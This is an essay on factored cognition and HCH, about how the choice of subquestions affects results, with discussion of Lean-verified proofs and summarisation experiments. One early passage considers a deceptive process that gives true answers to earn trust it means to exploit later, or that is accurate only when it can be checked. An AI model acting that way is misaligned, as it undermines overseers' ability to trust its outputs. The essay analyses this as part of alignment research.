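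𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets. In words, whatever she learns about what the two sets contain, her best guess about X is still whatever she expects 𝔼¹ to give. If she hears that 𝔼¹ puts X at 10 and 𝔼² puts it at 20, she expects about 10. A question-answering system is "ascription universal" if, with enough resources, it dominates any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to a given computation.

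Zhu asked whether HCH could do this for an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. He accepted that explicit verbal breakdowns are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but he saw no reason to think that such breakdowns could reproduce the intuitions behind the results. One commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover, find out why its methods worked and then reason in the same way, and that the resources needed for this could grow much faster than those needed to run the prover.

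Another reader, commenting on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, thought the legend was exaggerated. An experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation in the street problem within a minute and would commonly associate it with continued fractions, especially after working on them as much as Ramanujan had. The reader also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him. One of the notebooks already contained the well-known remark that 1,729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways.

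If Berndt is right, Ramanujan's flashes were old work that he could recall quickly. This makes them less mysterious but doesn't help factored cognition much. As Harth says, people acquire primitives through talent and long experience, and no participant can get years of experience in a fifteen-minute workspace. An expert can use the primitives she already has when she works in the tree, but the work there can't add much to them.

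Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. Suppose a process P keeps proposing theorems, and proofs keep confirming them. The reasoner can ask whether P has been right so far, as it would ask any other subquestion, and a good record supports trusting P on a theorem that nobody has proved yet. The reasoner has to do more only when the intuition reflects facts about the world that no such record could confirm. In the dangerous case, P produces truths to earn trust that it means to exploit later. To dominate P, the reasoner would have to know that P is doing this. It would need to know what P knows, but not everything about how P works.

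A commenter objected that the record is equally good evidence that P produces true statements exactly when someone can check them. The commenter thought this possibility might deserve close to even odds, which is too high for a scheme that relies on such judgments repeatedly. Christiano asked where the figure came from, and added that selective accuracy becomes catastrophic only if P is also working to push the system off course.

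### Checking an answer and checking a question

Christiano's reply depends on having theorems that people can prove. Ramanujan's account of the street problem shows why this matters for steering. He had one hunch that he should look for a continued fraction and another about which continued fraction it was. Adding up the house numbers confirms the second hunch, but it is only indirect evidence for the first, since it shows that the search produced an answer. Someone who tried one street after another would also have reached 288 and 204, but she could not have learned from that answer that a single formula covered every such street.

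The difference shows when two people answer the same question differently (this argument, too, is a reconstruction). If two participants compute 300 × 5019 and disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, and a third can find out who. If they are asked "What should I ask first?" and one says hobbies while the other says complaints, perhaps neither has made a mistake. A third participant could break the tie, but only by adding her own opinion. Even if all three said hobbies, they might agree only because they share a habit.

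People can firmly check some choices of subquestion, as the proof of the halving rule for permutations shows, but some answers are as hard to check as Chloe's rule. Christiano and colleagues discuss comparing two designs for a public transport system, which requires somebody to decide what risks are acceptable and how to weigh present costs against distant ones. There may be no other way to confirm those decisions either. The difference between answers and choices about what to ask is therefore one of degree, with people more often unable to check the choices.

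A steering hunch could still earn trust through a track record of the kind Christiano describes. A chess player's results reflect her sense of which moves to consider. Ana could follow Chloe's rule for twenty birthdays and note how pleased her friends were. But for the transport system, Christiano and colleagues observe that each new piece of evidence about long-term outcomes takes ten years to arrive. Keeping a record also requires deciding what counts as success, and someone has to choose the questions for that too. If Ana asks Mara only whether she likes baking with her proving basket, Chloe's rule will score well, but Ana still won't know that Mara has cold hands.

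## How much of the result depends on which questions are asked?

It would hardly matter that nobody examined Chloe's rule if any sensible set of questions would have led Ana to an equally good present. That may be nearly true for a birthday present, but there are reasons to think the choice of questions matters much more on problems that no participant knows how to begin. Harth gives the most detailed of these reasons, starting from a model of how much a person gains from each answer she receives.

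### Two models of progress

Harth gives each question q a difficulty d(q) and measures a person's progress on it by a number y. The person has solved the question once y reaches d(q). Each answer to a subquestion raises y, and Harth considers two ways to calculate the increase.

In the first model, each answer covers a fixed fraction c of the question's difficulty. If c is a tenth, ten answers are enough for any question, because a person with a harder question asks for more valuable help. Harth rejects this after trying it on three problems. In the first, someone has to write 1/(a + bi) in the form x + yi and asks how to make the denominator real. Once she is told to multiply top and bottom by a − bi, she is nearly finished. In the second, she has to prove that T² + T + I is not nilpotent for any operator T on seven-dimensional real space. Learning what "nilpotent" means takes her a small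 part of the way. The third is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If she asks what is known about the gaps between primes, she has hardly started.

In the second model, each answer adds a fraction c of the progress the questioner has already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Harth's example is a chess player who can ask what to do about an enemy bishop only after she has studied several lines of play and realised that the bishop can trap her queen in most of them. The questioner's progress after t questions is f(t) = f(t − 1) + c·f(t − 1), so if she starts with one unit of understanding, f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ. Harth offers this as an approximation, since real progress comes in jumps.

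He treats c as a constant. One can also read it as a measure of how well someone chooses questions, though this reading is a reconstruction. Suppose two people ask 50 questions each. With c = 0.1, the first ends up with about 117 times her initial understanding. With c = 0.2, the second ends up with about 9,100 times hers, so doubling the value of each question makes the result about 78 times as large. After only ten questions the figures are 2.6 and 6.2, so the better questioner's lead is modest on a problem that needs few questions and grows with each further question the problem requires.

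In the same model, the weaker questioner would also reach 9,100 if she could ask about 96 questions. She is therefore roughly half as fast, which is much less alarming than a factor of 78. A single wasted question also does little harm. If the better questioner learns nothing from one of her 50 questions, whether the first or the last, she still finishes at about 7,600. Large losses in this model come from consistently asking weaker questions when the number of questions is limited.

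### The alternating problem

Each person in HCH has such a limit. Harth compares someone at the top of the tree, who has perhaps an hour, with a single person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both choose each subquestion based on earlier answers. The person in the tree gets finished answers from her subtrees, while the solitary thinker may spend only a few seconds on each question, so Harth supposes that the solitary thinker gains a thousandth as much from each one.

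With c = 0.1, the solitary thinker needs about 48,000 questions to match what the person in the tree achieves with 50. But she has time for millions, and in this model a million would multiply her understanding by about 10⁴³. (Nobody should take that as a forecast of what a person could do in a century. It only illustrates how much the number of questions matters when progress compounds.)

The person in the tree can switch between asking and solving only as often as her hour allows. Harth calls this limit the alternating problem, and he thinks it is also where the induction behind HCH breaks down. For sufficiently hard questions, building up an understanding takes longer than she has, even if every subtree gives her a perfect answer.

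Harth sees no reason to expect that asking the tree which questions to ask would produce good ones. If good questions arise from the answers to earlier ones, nobody can simply think them up in advance, and finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem itself. His own posts on factored cognition are an example. He began with drafts called "Target systems" and "Dependency Graphs", each answering a subproblem he had set himself, and he could tell that both subproblems were poor only because he had written the drafts.

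Harth's argument works well against a subtree that only thinks about questions. The people in a subtree could instead try a few questions and report which ones helped, much as Ben could have had someone skim a week of Mara's messages before he recommended hobbies. They would then be solving a good part of the original problem, as Harth's argument predicts. But the questions only need to be good enough for someone to finish within her hour, and Harth's argument doesn't establish how much easier those are to find than perfect ones.

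A relay like the one in Ought's taxonomy also avoids the hour limit. The group can alternate between asking and solving as often as it likes, if each person's notes convey enough of her understanding.

### What gets lost between workspaces

Harth doubts that they do, and calls this the translation problem. Participants have to put whatever they want to tell each other into text, and someone who wasn't there has to understand it. If a subtree works for 1,000 hours and sends back a page, the person who asked reads that page without having done the 1,000 hours of thinking or acquired any of the primitives that the subtree's members might have picked up on the way.

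Ana may also miss the most useful thing anyone found. Suppose Dev had noticed that several of Mara's messages were about cold hands. Ana had asked about free time, so he reported the bread and left those messages out. Harth points out that a question deep in the tree can matter more to the overall problem than the question that prompted it, and the person at the top would never know.

The translation problem makes it hard to get help deciding what to ask next once the work is underway. At the start, anyone can understand "How should I approach this?" After 30 answers, the useful question is how to approach the problem given everything so far, which someone has to write down for a stranger. Harth thinks this is why people usually imagine asking meta-questions only once, at the beginning. Long summaries of earlier work also conflict with the aim of giving people small, independent tasks.

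The person in the workspace therefore does most of the later steering. That would be acceptable if finding the next subproblem were always of limited difficulty. Harth argues that it isn't, citing the familiar experience of getting stuck and wanting a new angle on the whole problem more than the solution to any subproblem. He speculates that working out the decomposition may be most of the work of thinking, and that this part mostly can't be decomposed. He bases this on introspection, largely his own while writing about a subject with no established methods. Someone introspecting on a more routine task, such as preparing a tax return, might conclude that most of the work was in the calculations.

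Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has a related worry. He pictures a person's understanding as many small routines that stay inactive until something triggers them. A programmer can get by with the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because a file path or a call to a system library will remind her of the exceptions. Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone speaks up only when a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. In factored cognition, she would present her report and leave before anyone made the suggestion. For this reason, Byrnes calls himself "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach. Harth shared the worry but replied that people might still solve the problem.

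The comparison helps explain why steering matters so much more in a tree than in a single head. If a colleague who tried the idea last week is at the meeting, she will tell the others without being asked. Once she has left, they find out only if somebody thinks to ask. A manual could tell participants to show every plan to a few newcomers and ask what might go wrong, but the newcomers would have only general knowledge and wouldn't know the results of last week's attempt.

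### Ten choices in a row

A simple search calculation, which is a reconstruction, gives another estimate of how much steering matters. Suppose that solving a problem takes ten choices of subquestion, each with exactly one option that leads to the solution. The group finds out only at the end whether it made a wrong choice, and then has to start over. If its guide picks the right option half the time, the probability of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, so the group needs 1,024 attempts on average. If the guide is right a tenth of the time, the group needs ten billion. A fivefold difference in accuracy on each choice therefore produces a nearly ten-million-fold difference in the average number of attempts.

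These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that the guide's chance of being right is the same at every step, whatever it chose before, that it learns nothing from failures, and that people recognise a solution when they reach one. The search is much shorter if many routes lead to a solution. With ten options at each step there are ten billion possible sequences, and if a million of them work, even a guide that chooses at random needs only about 10,000 attempts. Restarting achieves nothing if a model always takes its highest-ranked next step, because it would repeat the same sequence on every attempt.

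The result depends most on the assumption that errors stay hidden until the end. If the group can check each choice before making the next, a guide that is right half the time needs 20 tries at individual choices to solve the whole problem, and one that is right a tenth of the time needs 100. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* similarly describes splitting a problem as letting degrees of freedom "add up instead of multiply". But the group has to find a split that allows such checks, and it may not discover that a split is poor until the end. For example, a mathematician can ask for a lemma and get a correct proof of it, but still not know whether it will help with the theorem.

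### Can a large enough tree try everything?

Harth's scepticism about HCH assumes that the tree is not allowed to use brute force. Otherwise the tree could try every possible decomposition, and nobody would need to choose good ones. Harth excludes brute force because a model trained through amplification and distillation couldn't reproduce it. For example, HCH could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but the trained model could not.

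Rohin Shah isn't convinced that brute force should be ruled out. He thinks of amplification as approximating a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) people. Since each round of training adds a level, 99 rounds would be enough with perfect distillation, and he guesses that imperfect distillation might require about 100 times as many. With that many people, or even a billion, he doesn't expect the reasoning to look anything like an individual's, and he considers methods closer to brute force much more feasible.

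Shah's argument is strong when applied to the ten choices. Ten billion is about 2³³, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If every round of training doubles the number of attempts the model can stand in for, the weaker guide requires about 23 extra rounds, which a developer might gladly accept.

The difficulty is that the model has to learn to give, in one step, the answer that ten billion attempts would have produced. This may work where successful routes have something in common, as good moves in a board game do, because practice on some positions then helps with others. It won't work for guessing the combination of a safe, no matter how many other safes' combinations the model has been trained on.

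Questions also have no complete list like the one that the rules of chess supply for moves. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁴⁵ strings as long as Ben's 15-word question to Chloe, far more than the 10³⁰ people in Shah's imagined tree. Almost all the strings are nonsense, but somebody has to leave them out, so a search over questions starts from a shortlist such as Ana's. Steering can be less accurate when every question on the list is tried, because the right one can be anywhere on it. But the list still comes from a hunch, a rule or a learned prior.

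### Does it help to call people back?

The other reply is that Harth and Byrnes are describing weak HCH, in which each copy answers once and can't be consulted again. In strong HCH, participants can return to earlier copies and pass along pointers to their workspaces. Ana could ask Dev whether he had noticed anything else, or send a pointer to his workspace to whoever was looking into Mara's complaints. Harth agrees that this helps with missing context but thinks it doesn't help with the other problems he raises. A participant also has to think of returning to an earlier copy, and has to guess which one knows something relevant.

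Alex Zhu is more hopeful. He suggests that people who know no calculus might eventually design a rocket in strong HCH, because the knowledge would build up in a shared memory. Each person would contribute to a larger system of thought as an ant contributes to a colony, although Zhu says he is still somewhat confused about how this would work. He also argues that enough time can make up for a lack of talent. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes a person 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. On this view, weaker steering only makes the work slower, and a very large tree provides enough time. The argument holds only if the slower thinker eventually makes every step the faster one makes, which Harth denies for someone who has to work in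 separate hours.

Under *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and ten queries to the level below. Christiano thought such a tree might "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could use pointers, though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, doing about three million years of work in total. If the problem came down to the ten choices described above, and each attempt took one person one day, a guide that was right half the time would lead to about a million successes on average. With a guide that was right a tenth of the time, the whole tree would have roughly a one in ten chance of succeeding even once.

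Cousin_it was doubtful, because a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe what people at each level would do with their day. The question was in large part about who would ask for what, which the size of the tree doesn't determine.

### Known and unknown ways to split a problem

For many problems, the way to split them is common knowledge. A commenter on Harth's posts gives the example of a pizza chain that wants customers to order from their phones. The chain needs an iPhone app, an Android app and a connection from both to its existing order system. Someone who reviews the evidence on iron supplements can follow checks that medical reviewers worked out long ago. Such jobs can be enormous, and a tree would be very useful for screening 10,000 studies, but a mediocre choice of what to read first would only waste some time.

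John Wentworth accepts that splitting problems often works, as in production lines and competitive markets for interchangeable goods. But he thinks good ways to split a problem are scarce, and that people rarely find one for a problem nobody has split before. He bases this mainly on having worked in organisations as they tried to grow. A plan to solve AI alignment by factored cognition would need to split every subproblem, and Wentworth thinks a single one that people couldn't split might be enough to ruin the plan.

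Another commenter replied to Wentworth that the person at the top of HCH could forward a hard question unchanged to many teams instead of splitting it. She could have them try different approaches and criticise one another, and spend more than 99% of the tree's effort on catching mistakes. The result would then depend much less on anybody's first question. Wentworth answered that a person who knows too little to tell real expertise from prestigious fakery also knows too little to identify someone who can. If she asks the tree which questions she should ask, the people she consults may ask others the same thing. Wentworth asked where that ends, and how the person who finally writes the list could produce one "which doesn't miss any crucial questions".

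That person is in Chloe's position, but the stakes are higher than the choice of a present. How much the result depends on her questions varies, even among problems that are far beyond any one participant. Some of these problems are merely long, and others allow a test at every stage, as when programmers build a large system out of parts they can run separately. In those cases, people can choose questions fairly badly and still solve the problem, though they use more of the budget. They can't when the problem is new, each choice determines what the later ones will be about, and a bad choice stays hidden until late. Planning a city's public transport is largely this kind of problem. A team that begins by asking how to shorten journeys to the centre may spend years on routes and timetables before anyone asks whether people will still work there.

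## Can unchecked steering make an answer wrong if every sub-answer is checked?

A procedure is complete if it finds every right answer within its scope, and sound if it accepts no wrong ones. If city planners never ask whether people will still work in the city centre, they might end up with no plan, which is a failure of completeness that they would notice. Or they might produce a detailed plan based on a mistaken picture of the city. This is a failure of soundness, and they may start building because they don't know the plan is wrong.

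Poor steering threatens completeness, because a group that asks bad questions may run out of budget before it reaches an answer. It threatens soundness only for some kinds of conclusion. It can do the least harm in mathematics with machine-checked proofs.

### Where bad steering costs only time

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small theorem to show how this checking affects steering. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

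Suppose a model sets out to prove this and, for reasons nobody knows, proposes the lemma p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². The lemma is false, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Lean will reject every attempted proof of it, so the model has wasted some effort. If the model next proposes p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), Lean will accept a proof, and the theorem follows because neither factor is negative in the range. Checking these proofs doesn't require knowing why the model proposed either lemma.

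*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with much harder problems. A specialised prover model first tries four times to prove the whole theorem. If it fails, a general-purpose language model writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch that splits the theorem into unproved subgoals. Lean checks that the subgoals would together prove the theorem. The two models then try to prove the subgoals, and the system splits any they fail to prove, down to a fixed depth. If a subgoal still has no proof after that, the system starts again with a new split.

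Checking the split isn't enough by itself. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a similar system, also has Lean confirm that the assumed subgoals imply the theorem before any attempt to prove them. But a sketch with a false subgoal can pass this test, because anything follows from a contradiction, so every subgoal must also be proved.

Hilbert relies on judgment in places. When the prover can't prove a subgoal, the general-purpose model judges whether the subgoal is true and properly worded. If it wrongly rejects a good subgoal, the system abandons a promising approach. Wrongly approving a bad one means the system keeps trying to prove something that has no proof. Neither mistake makes the system accept a false theorem.

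Hilbert's results fit this picture. It solved 462 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and returned no proof, rather than a wrong one, for the other 198. On an easier set, one prover solved 74.6% of the problems with four attempts at each, and 99.2% when it worked inside Hilbert. On its own, with 8,192 attempts at each, the same prover reached 92.2%, so the extra computation made up for most of the missing guidance. But developers have to limit computation. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, ends failed branches so that they don't use unlimited computation. Under any such limit, a prover with a bad enough guide will miss theorems that it would have found with a good one.

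### What Lean leaves unchecked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formal Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and more as the company obtains them. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs could contain problems, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

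The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. In a tree of questions, a wrong sub-answer can likewise spread to every node that uses it.

Formal checking is good at finding such slips, including ones that human referees missed. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing one enormous proof in Lean. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, so a person who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of a theorem she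 didn't intend.

Varambally and colleagues list this quirk among the common faults in their system's subgoals. It does little damage there, because Lean checks whether a badly worded subgoal helps to prove the theorem. A badly worded theorem at the top is worse, because nothing above it would expose the mistake. People therefore have to read the top statement and its definitions carefully, but Lean can check the rest. This saves a lot of reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an OpenAI release in August 2026 presented ten results in 249 pages, with a Lean proof for each.

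The argument that people read may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the false factorisation and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted it, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have trusted a wrong argument.

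The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, people who study the paper to understand why the theorem holds may be studying reasoning that nobody has verified. Factored cognition promised reasoning that people could follow, so this is a loss even when the theorem is correct.

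Lean also cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of OpenAI's questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them rather than anyone at the company. If they are right, the model did the steering by choosing those problems as well as solving them, but this does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

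Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Omitting them doesn't affect whether the published theorems are correct, but it makes the model's capability harder to judge. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model may have solved more, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as those the company considered significant enough to publish. Readers who know the total won't assume that the model solved every problem it was given, but they still can't tell which kinds it fails to solve.

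### Five true findings out of ten

Logicians call deductive reasoning monotonic because adding premises to a valid proof never removes its conclusion. But when a conclusion rests on evidence, one more true finding can weaken or reverse it.

Suppose Ana wants to know whether Mara would use a proving basket, and at first thinks it as likely as not. Mara's messages contain ten relevant facts. Five of them each double the odds that she would use it:

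- she bakes every weekend
- her loaves spread too much in the oven
- she has just bought a good bread knife
- she asked a friend for some sourdough starter
- she is reading a book about rye

The other five each halve the odds:

- her cupboards are full
- she is about to move
- she gave away her last two kitchen gadgets
- she tends to drop a hobby by spring
- she likes the bowl she uses now

If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, Ana can simply multiply. With all ten, the odds are 1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so she is back at even odds. If she asks only the questions that turn up the first five, the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. (This example and the calculations based on it below are reconstructions.)

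An auditor would find no mistake in any of the sub-answers. The messages exist, Dev reported them accurately, and the multiplication is right. The odds are indeed 32 to 1 given those five facts alone. Ana goes wrong when she forgets that condition and treats the five facts as a fair sample of what the messages contain.

If Ana had drawn five of the ten questions at random, the same five answers would have justified her 97%. She would also have been very unlucky, since only one in 252 possible draws gives exactly the five favourable facts. The answers don't show whether she chose the questions at random or followed a hunch.

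The bias can be unintentional. If Chloe had told Ben that a good present builds on what someone already enjoys, he might have sent Ana to ask about Mara's baking. Ana would have kept finding reasons to buy baking equipment and would never have asked about Mara's cupboards.

Someone who accepts Harth's induction could fairly say that Ana's mistake is in her last step, not her steering, since five favourable facts don't imply 97% unless she also knows how she came to have those five. A careful Ana would say "32 to 1 on these five facts, and I don't know what else there is." But to decide whether to buy the basket, she also needs to know what she left out.

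### When a sceptical reader can undo the selection

Economists have studied what happens when a reader knows that someone chose what to show her. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows his product's quality and can withhold information but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever he discloses. Milgrom showed that the seller gains nothing by hiding bad news if buyers are suitably suspicious.

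Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, every score is equally likely, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If buyers infer nothing from silence, they will pay a silent seller 5.5, so every seller with a score of 6 or more will disclose it. Buyers then realise that the silent sellers have scores from 1 to 5 and pay them only 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 disclose too. This continues until only the seller with a 1 is silent, and buyers can infer his score from his silence.

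In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts examined how much the buyer has to know for this to work. She has to know what sort of information the seller has and which way he wants to push her. A less sophisticated buyer may still decide well if informed parties with opposed interests compete to persuade her, since an opponent can raise the question that the seller left out.

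Ana's example shows how much such knowledge helps. A reader who knows that there were ten facts and that somebody passed on only the favourable ones can infer that the five missing facts are unfavourable, and she returns to even odds. Suppose instead that she starts out thinking it equally likely that there were five facts or ten. Each fact has a two-in-three chance of being favourable if Mara would use the basket and a one-in-three chance if she wouldn't, which is why a fact doubles or halves the odds. After hearing exactly five favourable facts, the reader should arrive at odds of about 1.9 to 1, or 66%, which removes most of the error but not all of it.

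The reader of a tree is usually worse off than either of them. A seller's silence is informative because he knows the quality of his product. If a transcript contains nothing about cupboards, the most likely explanation is that nobody in the tree found out about them, so there is no hidden knowledge to infer. Chloe also has no stake in the answer, so a reader who suspects that her hunch skewed the questions can't tell whether it skewed them towards baking baskets or away from them, and can only become less confident in general.

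Written procedures help here because a reader can compare the transcript with them. If a manual for reviewing iron supplements requires a question about dose and the transcript has none, the gap is obvious. The reader can ask why, or assume the worst, as Milgrom's buyers do. This works only for questions that somebody thought to put in the manual.

### Deciding to stop

Ana could also have reached 97% without deliberately leaving out any question, if the five favourable facts had come up first and she had stopped there. The decision to stop should be discussed separately because it can look much worse or much better than it is.

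Suppose she goes through the ten facts in random order and stops as soon as the odds reach 4 to 1. In 120 of the 252 possible patterns of favourable and unfavourable facts, or 48%, she stops with a confident answer, even though all ten facts would have left her at even odds. This doesn't show that people who stop when they like the answer always mislead themselves.

That conclusion is too strong. The 48% comes from a case chosen because its facts balance, and Ana doesn't know in advance that she is in such a case. Suppose instead that she has an endless supply of facts, with the same two-in-three and one-in-three chances as before. If Mara would use the basket, the odds are certain to reach 4 to 1 eventually. If she wouldn't, they have a one in four chance of ever reaching it. So if the two possibilities start out equally likely, Ana is right four times for each time she is wrong when she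 stops at 4 to 1, as those odds imply. As long as her decision to stop depends only on answers in the record, a reader who sees the whole record can accept the final odds as they stand.

The decision causes trouble when it depends on something else. Suppose that after five favourable answers Ana vaguely remembers how small Mara's kitchen is, expects the next answer to be disappointing, and decides she has asked enough. Her transcript would be identical to one in which the budget happened to run out after five questions, so a reader couldn't tell that hers deserves less trust.

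She could hand the decision to Ben by asking, "Have I asked enough?" If he says yes, he is claiming that none of the unasked questions would change the conclusion enough to matter. Checking the existing answers does nothing to confirm that. Ben might test it by asking a few more questions, but he would then have to decide when to stop.

Nobody has to judge when to stop working on a Lean proof, because it is finished once Lean accepts it with no subgoals left. A fixed budget also removes this judgment, though more crudely, because the inquiry stops when the budget runs out, regardless of anyone's intuition about the next answer.

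### From proofs to value judgments

Checking the answers therefore protects a formal proof almost completely. The remaining risk is that the top-level theorem is the wrong one. People can reduce this risk by carefully reading the theorem's short statement.

Factual research is partly protected from unchecked steering, and how much depends on the form of the claim. If Ana wants to know whether Mara has ever mentioned cold hands, one genuine message in the archive settles it. The claim that Mara has never mentioned them depends on how thorough the search was. Most claims that researchers care about are closer to the second kind. To say that iron supplements help people like this patient, a reviewer has to weigh all the relevant trials. She can describe every trial in her review accurately and still be wrong because of the ones she never looked for. She is safest when the relevant material is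 finite and a fixed procedure covers all of it.

A forecaster has no finite archive to work through. Another consideration might always bear on whether Mara will still be baking next year, so checking the sub-answers protects the forecaster less than it protects the reviewer. But she can find out at the end of the year whether she was right. If she makes many forecasts and the things she calls 70% likely happen only half the time, something is wrong with her method, perhaps the questions she habitually asks. Asking too few questions needn't cause this mismatch. If what she leaves out isn't slanted, her forecasts can be vague and still match how often things happen.

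Checking sub-answers helps least when the question calls for a value judgment, and the mistake may not show up later. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Participants in a tree ask how many years each patient would gain, get accurate answers of twelve and nine, and recommend the first patient. Nobody asks how long the two have been waiting, and the second has waited six years longer. The first patient may live twelve more years, as predicted, and the hospital will have no reason to think anything went wrong. If the hospital had decided beforehand that only years gained should count, the recommendation would follow from the answers almost as firmly as a theorem follows from its lemmas. Otherwise, whoever asked only about years gained made much of the decision, probably without realizing it.

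## Who chose the questions in the experiments?

The hospital's tree left out waiting times because no participant thought to ask about them. To measure how often this happens, researchers could give two groups the same hard problem. One group would come up with its own subquestions and could reason about its approach at any time, while the other would get a list of subquestions from somebody who already understood the problem. None of the experiments below makes this comparison. Ought meant to build trees in which participants reason about their own approach, but fuller versions were still planned when Stuhlmüller answered readers' questions about the project. The experiments up to then had been small, and their participants already knew the research.

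In most of the experiments that people did run, the steering came from outside the tree, often from someone who knew the right answer.

### Splits that designers fixed in advance

In 2022, Wentworth complained that newcomers to AI alignment were learning about factored cognition from two papers in which researchers chose tasks that are easy to split and hard-coded the splits. He didn't name the papers, but the description fits the 2018 amplification paper and a 2021 OpenAI project on summarising books.

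In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program chose every subquestion, so they tested whether a model could learn from good splits without being told the correct answers to the full questions. Christiano and colleagues found that on all five tasks the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. They also argue that a split needn't be efficient. If ten copies of a model do even 10% better together than one does alone, the group's answers are worth learning from, and the next round can start from a better model. If this is right, mediocre choices of subquestions might be enough. The experiments don't test this, because the program's splits were good and nobody tried the same tasks with worse ones.

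The book project had a much harder task and even less steering. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cuts the book into chunks and the model summarises each one. The program then joins several summaries, the model summarises the result, and this continues until one summary covers the whole book. Every node gets the same request, to summarise the text it is given, and no node can ask anything. The people who rate a summary during training compare it only with that text, so they don't have to read the book.

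For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were rated well below the human ones. The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from one level of summarizing to the next.

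Even the places where the program cut the text affected what readers learned about a book. The team could get noticeably different summaries of the same book by changing the random seed that set the boundaries between chunks, though hardly anyone would call that a judgment about how to approach a novel.

Other errors came from the lack of questions. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A participant in one of Ought's workspaces could have asked, "Her hand for what?" Wu and colleagues think a learned way of splitting books might fix some of these mistakes, but they doubt it would fix all of them, because a growing love or resentment may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A participant could ask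 the reader of every chapter to look for signs of a love story, but only if she already suspected one.

Some of this no longer applies, because newer models can read a whole novel at once, while the 2021 model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Searching material too large for the newer models still requires deciding what to look for.

### A million moves, and fewer than two hundred

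In the most striking recent result for splitting tasks, the designers chose the split beforehand. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models make all of these moves without a mistake. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong would, on average, make its first mistake around the hundredth move.

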